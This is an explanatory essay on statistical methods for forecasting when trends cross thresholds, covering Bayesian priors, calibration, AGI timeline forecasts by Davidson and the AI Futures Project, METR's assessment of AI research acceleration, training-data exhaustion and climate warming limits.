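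For Arctic ice, the choice of definition matters even more than natural variability. In the high-emissions simulations, Septembers are consistently ice-free only from the late 2060s, according to Carbon Brief's *How predictable is the first ice-free Arctic summer?*. That is roughly 15 to 35 years after the first ice-free September. With moderate emissions, only a few simulations are consistently ice-free by 2080, so a forecaster could correctly predict the first ice-free September in the 2040s or 2050s but give no date before 2080 for consistently ice-free Septembers.

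Before they see the data, forecasters should fix the definition of a crossing, including how often they will take readings and how long a crossing must last. Otherwise they can choose whichever definition makes their date look right, and when the trend is slow, different definitions may give dates decades apart. A strict definition also delays scoring the forecast, since nobody can confirm a 20-year average until the twentieth year is over.

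## Bayesian estimates of crossing dates

A Bayesian forecaster can handle uncertainty about the level, the slope, the shape of the curve, the threshold and random fluctuation in one calculation. The forecaster gives each unknown a prior, then uses the data to update the priors into a posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of any set of values is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of seeing the data if those values were true.

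1. Choose priors for the level, the slope and the threshold, and a prior weight for each shape of curve.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to get the posterior.
3. Draw one set of values from the posterior and simulate the future path they imply. Add random fluctuations if the first crossing matters rather than the trend crossing.
4. Record the date when the path reaches the threshold, or "never" if it doesn't.
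5. Repeat thousands of times. The share of paths that have crossed by each year is the probability by that date.

The last three steps resemble those of the bootstrap, but here the share of "never" results is the probability that the crossing won't happen, given the data and the priors.

### The calculation for the index

In the noisy case, the gap is 40 points, give or take 4, and the slope is 4 points a year, give or take 2. A flat prior treats every value as equally plausible beforehand. With flat priors on the gap and the slope, the posterior for each is a normal distribution around its estimate. The resulting distribution of crossing times is the curve from the first section, with a median of 10 years.

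Now suppose that similar indices have typically risen by 2 points a year, give or take 2. When the prior and the sampling error are both normal, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the data's estimate, weighted by 1 ÷ (standard error)². Here the prior and the data are equally precise, so the posterior slope is halfway between them, at 3 points a year, with a standard error of 1.4. The median moves to 13.3 years. In the steady case the data have four times the weight of the prior, and the same prior moves the median only to 11.1 years.

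Now suppose the threshold is loosely defined, with a standard deviation of 3 points, which raises the standard error of the gap from 4 points to 5. Suppose also that the forecaster gives a 10% weight to a curve that levels off below the threshold, and that the data don't change this weight.

| Assumptions, noisy case | Median wait | Crossed by year 10 | Crossed by year 20 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
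| Flat priors | 10 years | 50% | 84% | 2% |
| Prior slope of 2, give or take 2 | 13.3 years | 25% | 76% | 2% |
| The same, with a loose threshold and a 10% chance of levelling off | 14.3 years | 23% | 68% | 12% |

The prior on the slope accounts for most of the change in the chance of crossing by year 10, and the chance of levelling off accounts for nearly all the change in the chance of never crossing. In the last row, the cumulative chance of crossing never reaches 90%.

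Forecasters sometimes skip the simulation and run a model once with every parameter at its median, which may not give the median date. For the table's last row it would give 13.3 years, because a single run uses the most likely shape and ignores the one that levels off. The difference is larger when several things have to happen. Suppose a project needs two independent indices to cross, each with a median of 10 years (the table's first row). A single run at the medians has both crossing in year 10, but the chance that both have crossed by then is 25%. That chance reaches 50% in about year 14. If either index would be enough, the median is just under 8 years.

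### Dates without a mean

The table gives medians because nearly flat slopes make the mean date infinite, as they did in the bootstrap. A little calculus shows when this happens. For a gap *G* and a slope *s* with probability density *p*(*s*), the mean over the positive slopes would be

∫ (*G* ÷ *s*) × *p*(*s*) d*s*.

When the slope *s* is close to zero, *p*(*s*) is nearly constant at *p*(0), which leaves the integral of 1 ÷ *s*. That integral is a logarithm that grows without limit as the slope approaches zero. So the mean is infinite whenever the density is positive at zero, even if the forecaster has ruled out negative slopes and is certain that the trend will cross. The median and the probability of crossing by a given date still exist.

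A simulation can hide the problem. In the steady case, the estimated slope is four standard errors above zero, so *p*(0) is tiny, and including slopes ten times closer to zero adds only four or five days to the mean. A run of 10,000 draws will give a mean of about 10.8 years, and a second run will nearly always agree. Only about one run in 75 includes a slope between 0 and 0.01 points a year, and one such draw raises the run's mean by at least 0.4 years. In the noisy case, each tenfold step towards zero adds two and a half years.

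Stopping the simulation at a fixed year hides it too, if the program counts every path that hasn't crossed as crossing in the final year. With flat priors in the noisy case, the average date is 16 years away if the simulation stops after 100 years and 39 if it stops after 1,000. The median is 10 years away in both simulations.

The missing mean matters in practice when the slope is uncertain enough for estimates near zero to turn up. Parker, Vining and colleagues, in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, consider instruments whose readings rise in a straight line with the quantity they measure. If the slope is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.01, zero is a hundred standard deviations away and will never turn up in practice. Some engineers therefore think the missing mean is a technicality, which is fair for good instruments and for METR's 2025 growth rate. But in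 one of the paper's simulations, with six readings and large errors, the slope was only four standard errors from zero, as in our steady case. The delta-method intervals averaged about 4 to 6 units wide, but their widths had a standard deviation of 45 to 100 because a few nearly flat lines gave enormous intervals. With errors a fifth of the size, that standard deviation was about 0.2.

McCulloch (2010) warns in *Posterior Confidence Intervals in Linear Calibration Problems* that averaging several such ratio estimates may give a result no more tightly concentrated than a single estimate.

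The mean exists if the prior makes slopes near zero unlikely enough, as a lognormal prior does. Its value then depends on the exact shape of the prior near zero, where the data usually provide very little information.

### A flat prior on which scale?

Forecasters who want to stay neutral often choose a flat prior, but whether a prior is flat depends on the scale. This example again uses a logarithmic index that is ten doublings below its threshold. The estimated growth rate is one doubling a year, with a standard error of 0.25 in the steady case and 0.5 in the noisy one.

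A flat prior on the doubling time gives the range from 1 to 2 years the same probability as the range from 101 to 102 years. The first range corresponds to growth rates of 0.5 to 1 doubling a year, and the second to rates of about 0.0098 to 0.0099. The prior therefore concentrates probability near zero growth.

In the noisy case, the data can't rule out very long doubling times. Zero growth is two standard errors from the estimate, so the data are about 14% as likely under a doubling time of a million years as under the best estimate of one year. The same 14% applies to every very long doubling time, and doubling times have no upper limit, so the posterior has an infinite total and isn't a probability distribution. To get a date, the forecaster has to cap the doubling time. The table shows the results, ignoring the error in the gap.

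| Flat prior on | Cap on doubling time | Median wait, steady case | Median wait, noisy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | none | 10 years | 10 years |
| Logarithm of growth rate | 10 years | 11 years | 14 years |
| Logarithm of growth rate | 100 years | 11 years | 18 years |
| Doubling time | 10 years | 12 years | 32 years |
| Doubling time | 100 years | 12 years | 410 years |

In the noisy case with a flat prior on doubling time, the estimated crossing date depends mostly on the prior's upper limit. In the steady case, the limit barely affects the median but still determines the late tail. Raising it from 10 to 100 years increases the chance of waiting more than a century from zero to about 5%. With a flat prior on the growth rate instead, that chance is below 0.02%.

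*Noninformative Prior Bayesian Analysis for Statistical Calibration Problems* (Eno, 1999) explains the statistician Harold Jeffreys's rule for choosing priors, which gives the same answer on every scale. For a growth rate with normal errors of known size, the rule gives a flat prior on the growth rate. Following the rule makes the forecaster consistent, but it doesn't provide evidence about how fast the quantity is growing. If there is a record of how fast similar quantities have grown, it is better than any of the priors in the table.

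### The dispute over calibration

Statisticians were arguing about this choice long before anyone applied it to AI. Their problem was calibration, also called inverse regression. In an example that Eno analyses, a laboratory can measure an enzyme in blood with a slow, accurate method or with a quick, noisy machine. It tests some samples both ways and fits a line for the machine's reading against the true concentration. For a new patient it has only a reading, so it solves the line backwards:

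concentration = (reading − intercept) ÷ slope.

This formula gives a crossing date if time replaces concentration and the threshold replaces the reading. Unlike a new reading, which has its own random error, a threshold is often known exactly.

Bruce Hoadley (1970) assumed that the unknown concentration was independent of the line's intercept and slope. With a flat prior on the concentration, the posterior falls off so slowly at extreme values (as 1 ÷ *x*) that its total is infinite. Hoadley called the resulting estimator "nonsensical". Avenhaus, Höpfinger and Jewell (1980), in *Approaches to Inverse Linear Regression*, conclude that a sensible answer seems to require a proper prior, whose probabilities add up to 1. Hoadley studied one centred on the average concentration in the calibration samples. That is reasonable for a patient who resembles the earlier ones, but for a crossing date it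 would centre the prior in the middle of the historical record, which makes little sense for an event that hasn't happened yet.

In 1981 Hunter and Lamboy assumed instead that the expected reading was independent of the line. Their posterior falls off as 1 ÷ *x*², fast enough for a finite total but too slowly for a finite mean. Eno proves the same for a family of "reference" priors, which statisticians design to let the data contribute as much as possible.

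The discussants of the 1981 paper objected. Hill pointed out that a flat prior on the expected reading implies a prior on the concentration proportional to the slope. He, Lawless, Lwin and Orban thought Hoadley's assumption was more natural. For blood samples it is, because the enzyme concentration in a patient's blood doesn't depend on the machine that measures it.

McCulloch defends Hunter and Lamboy by arguing that the factor Hill objected to is constant for any given slope, so it cancels when the posterior is scaled to add up to 1. But the constant is different for each slope. Scaling the posterior separately for each slope has the same effect as putting Hill's factor into the prior, so the assumption is still there.

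For crossing dates, Hunter and Lamboy's assumption is the better one. A crossing date depends partly on the slope, since a steeper trend crosses sooner, whereas a patient's enzyme level doesn't depend on the machine's slope. It is therefore more natural to have separate beliefs about the gap and the slope and calculate the date from them. Flat priors on the gap and the slope give the 10-year median in the noisy case. Flat priors on the date and the slope, as in Hoadley's rejected version, give a median of 14 years if the forecaster rules out dates beyond 100 years and 18 years if the limit is 1,000, and the median keeps rising with the limit.

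Forecasters can't use the calibration intervals unchanged. McCulloch's intervals stay bounded even when Fieller's don't, partly because they count a negative slope as a crossing on the other side of the data. That is reasonable in calibration, where an unknown temperature or concentration can lie on either side, but doing the same with the noisy index would be the bookkeeping error described under the bootstrap.

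None of this matters much when the slope is well measured. In the enzyme example, the slope is about 46 standard errors above zero. For a reading in the middle of the range, every method Eno tried gave a concentration of 4.62. For a reading at the top, the estimates ranged from 6.44 to 6.47.

### Davidson's forecast of AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Bayesian reasoning to a threshold without fitting a trend. Writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, he asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by the end of 2036. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already were, using only the effort put into AI since the field began in 1956 and the fact that nobody had yet built AGI.

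In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the prior on that chance is flat, a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes. After 64 failed years, this gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. These results depend on the length of a trial. The 91% figure becomes 99% if a trial lasts a month and 83% if it lasts two years.

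Davidson replaced the flat prior with one that the forecaster sets through two numbers. The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes controls how strongly later failures count. It works as if the forecaster had already seen some imaginary trials, of which that many succeeded. With a first-trial probability of 1/*N* and *v* virtual successes, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is

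1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*).

If the chance starts at 1/100, a hundred failures reduce it to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

For yearly trials, Davidson's central choice was a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, which is equivalent to 299 virtual failures. Adding the 64 real failures up to 2020 gives β = 363. The chance of no success next year is then 363/364, the year after that 364/365, and so on. When these are multiplied together nearly everything cancels, so

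chance of no AGI in the next *n* years = β ÷ (β + *n*).

The probability of no AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 363 ÷ 379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by then is 4.2%. The median wait is 363 years. The expected wait, which is the sum of β ÷ (β + *n*) over all future years, is infinite, even though the model makes AGI certain to arrive eventually. As with the index, this is because the prior density is positive at a yearly chance of zero.

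With two virtual successes, the density at zero vanishes and the expected wait becomes 663 years, but the chance by 2036 rises only from 4.2% to 4.7%. The number of virtual successes, which determines whether the wait has a finite mean, therefore hardly affects the probability that Davidson set out to estimate.

The first-trial probability matters far more. Davidson based it on comparisons such as how long research fields have taken to build ambitious technologies and how often mathematicians solve well-known conjectures (about 1 in 170 a year). He considered all these arguments fairly weak and preferred a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the chance of a crossing by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9% and shortens the median wait from 1,063 years to 163.

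The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial and when the count starts. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, and then each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing quickly, so there would be many trials before 2036, and his central estimates rose to 8% and 15% respectively. Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the yearly-trial estimate from 8.9% to 12% if the first-trial probability is 1/100, but leaves it at 1.5% if that probability is 1/1000.

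Davidson then took a weighted average of the three versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. By 2100 the central figure was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the model from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chance reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% after 2100.

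### How much comes from the prior

Davidson's Bayesian model assigns an explicit probability to the threshold never being crossed, and readers can see and change each of its assumptions. Davidson published an online tool for this and encouraged readers to enter their own numbers.

The data may still barely change those assumptions. If AGI is possible and the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of no success in 64 years was 82%. Seeing no success therefore raises a 10% prior probability that AGI is impossible to only about 12%. A 40% prior would rise to about 45%, so the record does little to bring people with these two priors closer together. Davidson listed as a weakness that the model leaves out evidence of how close AI is to the goal, which some people would consider the most important evidence available.

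Forecasters can check how much the data contributed by running the model with and without them. If the two distributions of dates are nearly the same, as they were for the singularity model fitted to METR's results, the forecast comes almost entirely from the prior. They can also rerun the model with other defensible priors. Changing the scale of a flat prior moves the median by two years for the steady index but can move it by four centuries for the noisy one. When the median moves that much, the forecaster needs more data on the slope, or real knowledge of how such quantities grow, before any median is worth publishing.

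## AI timelines

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has published an unusually full record of its dates, its reasons for changing them and the spread around them. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The group now defines AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

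| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

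The oldest entries are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and Lifland later guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. The milestone also changed. Kokotajlo's 2030 date was for a "point of no return", and Lifland's 2060 date was for "transformative AI".

Kokotajlo's median dropped to 2027 in late 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI. It rose to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. They estimated when AI would master a set of benchmark tasks, then added time for the parts of real work that the benchmark leaves out. By November 2025 Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

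Lifland moved his AGI forecast from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. He then moved it to 2038, the largest change in his record. He no longer remembers exactly why, but he suspects GPT-4 was part of the reason. He moved to 2035 partly because he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. In December 2024 an early version of the group's own model gave shorter timelines than he expected, and he moved to 2032. The following summer he moved back to 2033, partly because of corrections to that model, and he later moved to 2035 because of early results from its successor.

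That successor came out in December 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Most of the difference came from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less from new evidence about AI.

### What the newspapers compared

Several newspapers' reports on the new model made the change look larger than it was. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project explains that the articles mixed up the mode, the median and the date from a single run of the model with every parameter set to its median.

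Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 in the scenario's title because it was still his modal year, and also "because it would be annoying to change". The newspapers compared this old mode with the new model's run at median parameters, and the *Washington Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. Several newspapers credited Kokotajlo with the date on the model's website, which at the time used Lifland's parameters.

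Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from the modal year of his earlier forecast instead of its median makes the delay look a year longer.

The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It published all the figures side by side and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters. In November 2025, it had already added a note to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 was the modal year and the medians were somewhat later.

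### Which capability counts

In 2026 the group began updating its forecasts every few months. The headline milestone for the first two updates was the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland settled on 4.5.

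Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he reduced this to one year. On a plain exponential that starts from one hour, the faster doubling brings a horizon of three working years forward by about 19 months. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six. (The group's model is more complicated, and his median moved by about 18 months in all.)

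Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They add that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. METR's January 2026 note showed that changing the parameter for this acceleration can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

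The same note explains why very long horizons have no settled meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. A system with a three-year horizon might do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might do the whole job alone. METR can't tell which from its data, because none of its tasks involve back-and-forth with a person. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight than on software tasks. If horizons on those visual tasks doubled every four months, they would take about two years to reach the current level for software.

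For the August update, the group therefore looked for a quantity with a clearer threshold and chose coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

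Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, delays the date by only about four months. The date is more sensitive to the estimate of today's uplift. If that is 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly a lower bound based on a METR study, the excess over 1 has to grow 475-fold and the date moves to spring 2030. If it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the date moves to autumn 2027. Uplift has a clearer threshold than time horizons do, but its current level is less certain.

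The update also used company revenue, and all three methods gave fairly similar dates. The forecasters combined them with their own judgement to get these dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
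| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10% dates for an Automated Coder differ by five months, their medians by about two years, and their 90% dates by 40 years. They disagreed mostly about how late it could come.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Less than three months later, new evidence moved all the forecasts again. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

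METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is an internal index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since then. METR put the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

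Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

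The guess matters for dates because an acceleration that comes from AI may cause further acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research work it would take to double the overall pace of AI progress. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Growth in computing power supplies part of that progress, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

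Squaring makes the result sensitive to the first step, since changing that step's value from two to three raises the result from four to nine. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

The assessment also shows how hard it can be to date a crossing that may already have happened. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI makes overall progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version of that report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.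 In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thought it already had.

### The November dates

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Adding 80% of the 0.9 increase to 1 gives the same figure. Using the ratio of 1.4 for all developers gives 1.3 instead. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches a speed-up of 1.7 in about April 2027, so on this measure the real world was five months ahead.

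That surprised even Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than anyone else in the group. His August version of the model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

The update focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder. A company reaches it roughly when it would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In the group's 2025 forecasts, the two milestones could be far apart. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. If it was not, the forecast estimated that people working without AI would need about four years to get from one to the other, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

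The authors used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
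| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if AI research becomes self-sustaining | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Two of the methods each gave two dates. For research judgement, the date depends on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters. For speed-up per point, the calculation gives December if the staff reports are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier, so that all the speed-up came since.

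The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several extend trends in Anthropic's own data, so a fault in those data would shift all of their dates at once.

The filtered model gives the earliest date. It runs the existing simulations and keeps only those in which AI speeds up progress by the amount METR's estimates imply. The remaining runs tend to start with better research judgement than the straight-line method assumes, and in them AI can keep accelerating its own development. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later.

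Filtering treats the 1.7 as a fact, although it depends on METR's guess of 80%. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, and thinks a report like METR's is five times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises only to about 17%. For the chance to reach 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real. A forecaster might reasonably trust METR that much, or conclude that the original 4% was too low. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model that could explain the surprise, but reached no strong conclusions.

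Their own forecasts drew on more than the filter. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the update in his commentary, *Quickly, There's No Time*, but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought much of the change should have come months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their pace of work. He also warned that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change the timing.

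In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thought the evidence strongly favoured an earlier date for fully automated AI research, because AI was better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He thought the evidence only moderately supported the idea that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

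### When the training data run out

Another much-quoted AI date is an intersection date, the point at which language models' training sets catch up with the supply of human-written text. Training sets have grown much faster than that supply. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that high-quality text would run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In a new version published in 2024, they projected that models would be using the whole stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

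The two trends have very different slopes, so this date doesn't have the weakness of the Olympic sprint forecast. Training sets were growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, while the stock of text grew slowly. The main change between the two versions was the estimate of how much usable text there was. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and papers, which made the stock about five times larger. They had also found that models could train on the same text several times, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five. Together these findings raise the estimate by a factor of 10 to 25, and demand growing at 2.4 times a year takes roughly two and a half to four years to increase that much.

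The 2022 date for high-quality text has passed, and METR's assessment found that Anthropic's progress sped up at about that time. The 2024 range has only just begun, so it is largely untested. Outsiders would also find it hard to test, because the leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets.

Progress could also continue after developers run out of text for training. Davidson attributes part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model had no separate limit on data and assumed that data would improve in step with algorithms. Lifland guessed that adding a data limit would make timelines a bit longer, at least where companies can't fully rely on synthetic data, which AI systems generate.

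### Do the revisions discredit the dates?

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and December 2030 a year later. By November 2026, he and his co-authors were giving roughly even odds of TED-AI before 2028. A sceptic could conclude that such dates are uninformative, since this one moved about three and a half years later and then most of the way back within two years.

A good forecaster's median should move as evidence arrives. Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution whose middle 80% spans ten years, which implies a standard deviation of 3.90 years. If a year of evidence narrows that span to eight years, the standard deviation falls to 3.12. The median should then typically move by √(3.90² − 3.12²), or about 2.3 years, in either direction. A median that stayed still would suggest that the forecaster had learned little or ignored the evidence.

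Most of the group's forecast revisions up to August 2026 look ordinary by this standard. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, with a median of mid-2032. By August 2026, the median was two and a half years earlier, still well inside that range.

The November change is harder to excuse. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be able to code, so anyone who expects one in 2027 must expect an Automated Coder by the end of that year. Lifland's August median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, so his forecast moved at least two years earlier in three months. That is a large change in probability, because his August forecast gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and didn't reach 50% until 2030. Two years is small relative to the 80% range of 43 years, but nearly all of that range is a long late tail.

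If a forecaster uses evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If earlier and later were equally likely each time, five moves in the same direction would happen about one time in sixteen. This is weak evidence that he was reacting too slowly, though a little stronger than the one-in-sixteen figure implies, because a median tends to drift later as time passes without AGI arriving.

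Some of the changes came from the forecasters' own calculations. The December 2025 model pushed coding automation back by years without much new evidence, and within a year the forecasters had more than reversed that shift. Lifland had also regularly added time for unknown errors in his models. The old model put a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he chose 2030, and a year ago he thought 2030 looked more accurate. If the November forecast is right, both dates were too late. An interval that allows only for uncertainty within one model doesn't cover changes like these, and the chance of less than 4% came from a single model.

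The dates look more credible when compared with progress so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In August the group put it at 70–90%. (These figures cover the scenario's quantitative predictions in general, while the five-month lead in November concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research.) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic, AI experts less so, and company leaders slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected in six months generally took six to eighteen.

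The early dates in the group's forecasts also moved much less than the medians, at least until November. Lifland's 10% date for an Automated Coder was mid-2027 in December 2025 and June 2027 in August 2026. In those eight months, his median moved by two and a half years and his 90% date by about fifteen years.

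## Climate thresholds

Climate scientists have longer records than AI forecasters and better understand what drives the trends they study, but their estimated crossing dates also disagree. Recent estimates for reaching 2 °C of warming span about 11 years, and those for the collapse of a major Atlantic current span thousands of years.

### Several dates for 1.5 °C

The first calendar year in which the global temperature averaged more than 1.5 °C above its 1850–1900 level was 2024. This didn't breach the Paris Agreement's limit, because scientists judge that limit by long-term warming, usually a 20-year average.

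The 20-year crossing date is the middle of the first 20-year period that averages 1.5 °C, so nobody can confirm it until about ten years later. Reschenhofer (2025), in *The latest monthly highs suggest that the 1.5°C Paris Agreement threshold will…*, discusses a finding by Bevacqua and colleagues that the first single year above a warming level typically falls within the first 20-year period that averages that level. If 2024 was the first year of the 1.5 °C period, the crossing date is about 2034, or earlier if the period began before 2024.

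A fitted trend gives a crossing date without the wait for a complete 20-year average. The two dates are the same when warming is linear, but the average crosses the threshold earlier when warming accelerates, because the later years raise it more than the earlier years lower it. If the warming rate increases by 0.17 °C per decade each decade, the average is about 0.03 °C above the trend at the middle of the 20-year period. At a warming rate of 0.45 °C per decade, the average therefore crosses about seven months before the trend.

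The date when a temperature trend crosses a threshold depends on how heavily the forecaster smooths the data. Reschenhofer fitted the same monthly temperatures with three strengths of smoothing and extended each trend using its slope from the last five years. The lightest smoothing gave a crossing in December 2027, the middle one gave May 2031, and the heaviest gave no crossing in the near future.

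Reschenhofer then simulated random temperatures around these trends. Even if the trend crossed 1.5 °C in December 2027, the chance of at least eight months above 1.5 °C, as happened in 2024, was less than 5%. He concluded that the trend would probably cross sooner. But an unlikely run of warm months can happen by chance, and later data suggest that the trend was still below 1.5 °C in mid-2026.

### From 1.5 °C to 2 °C

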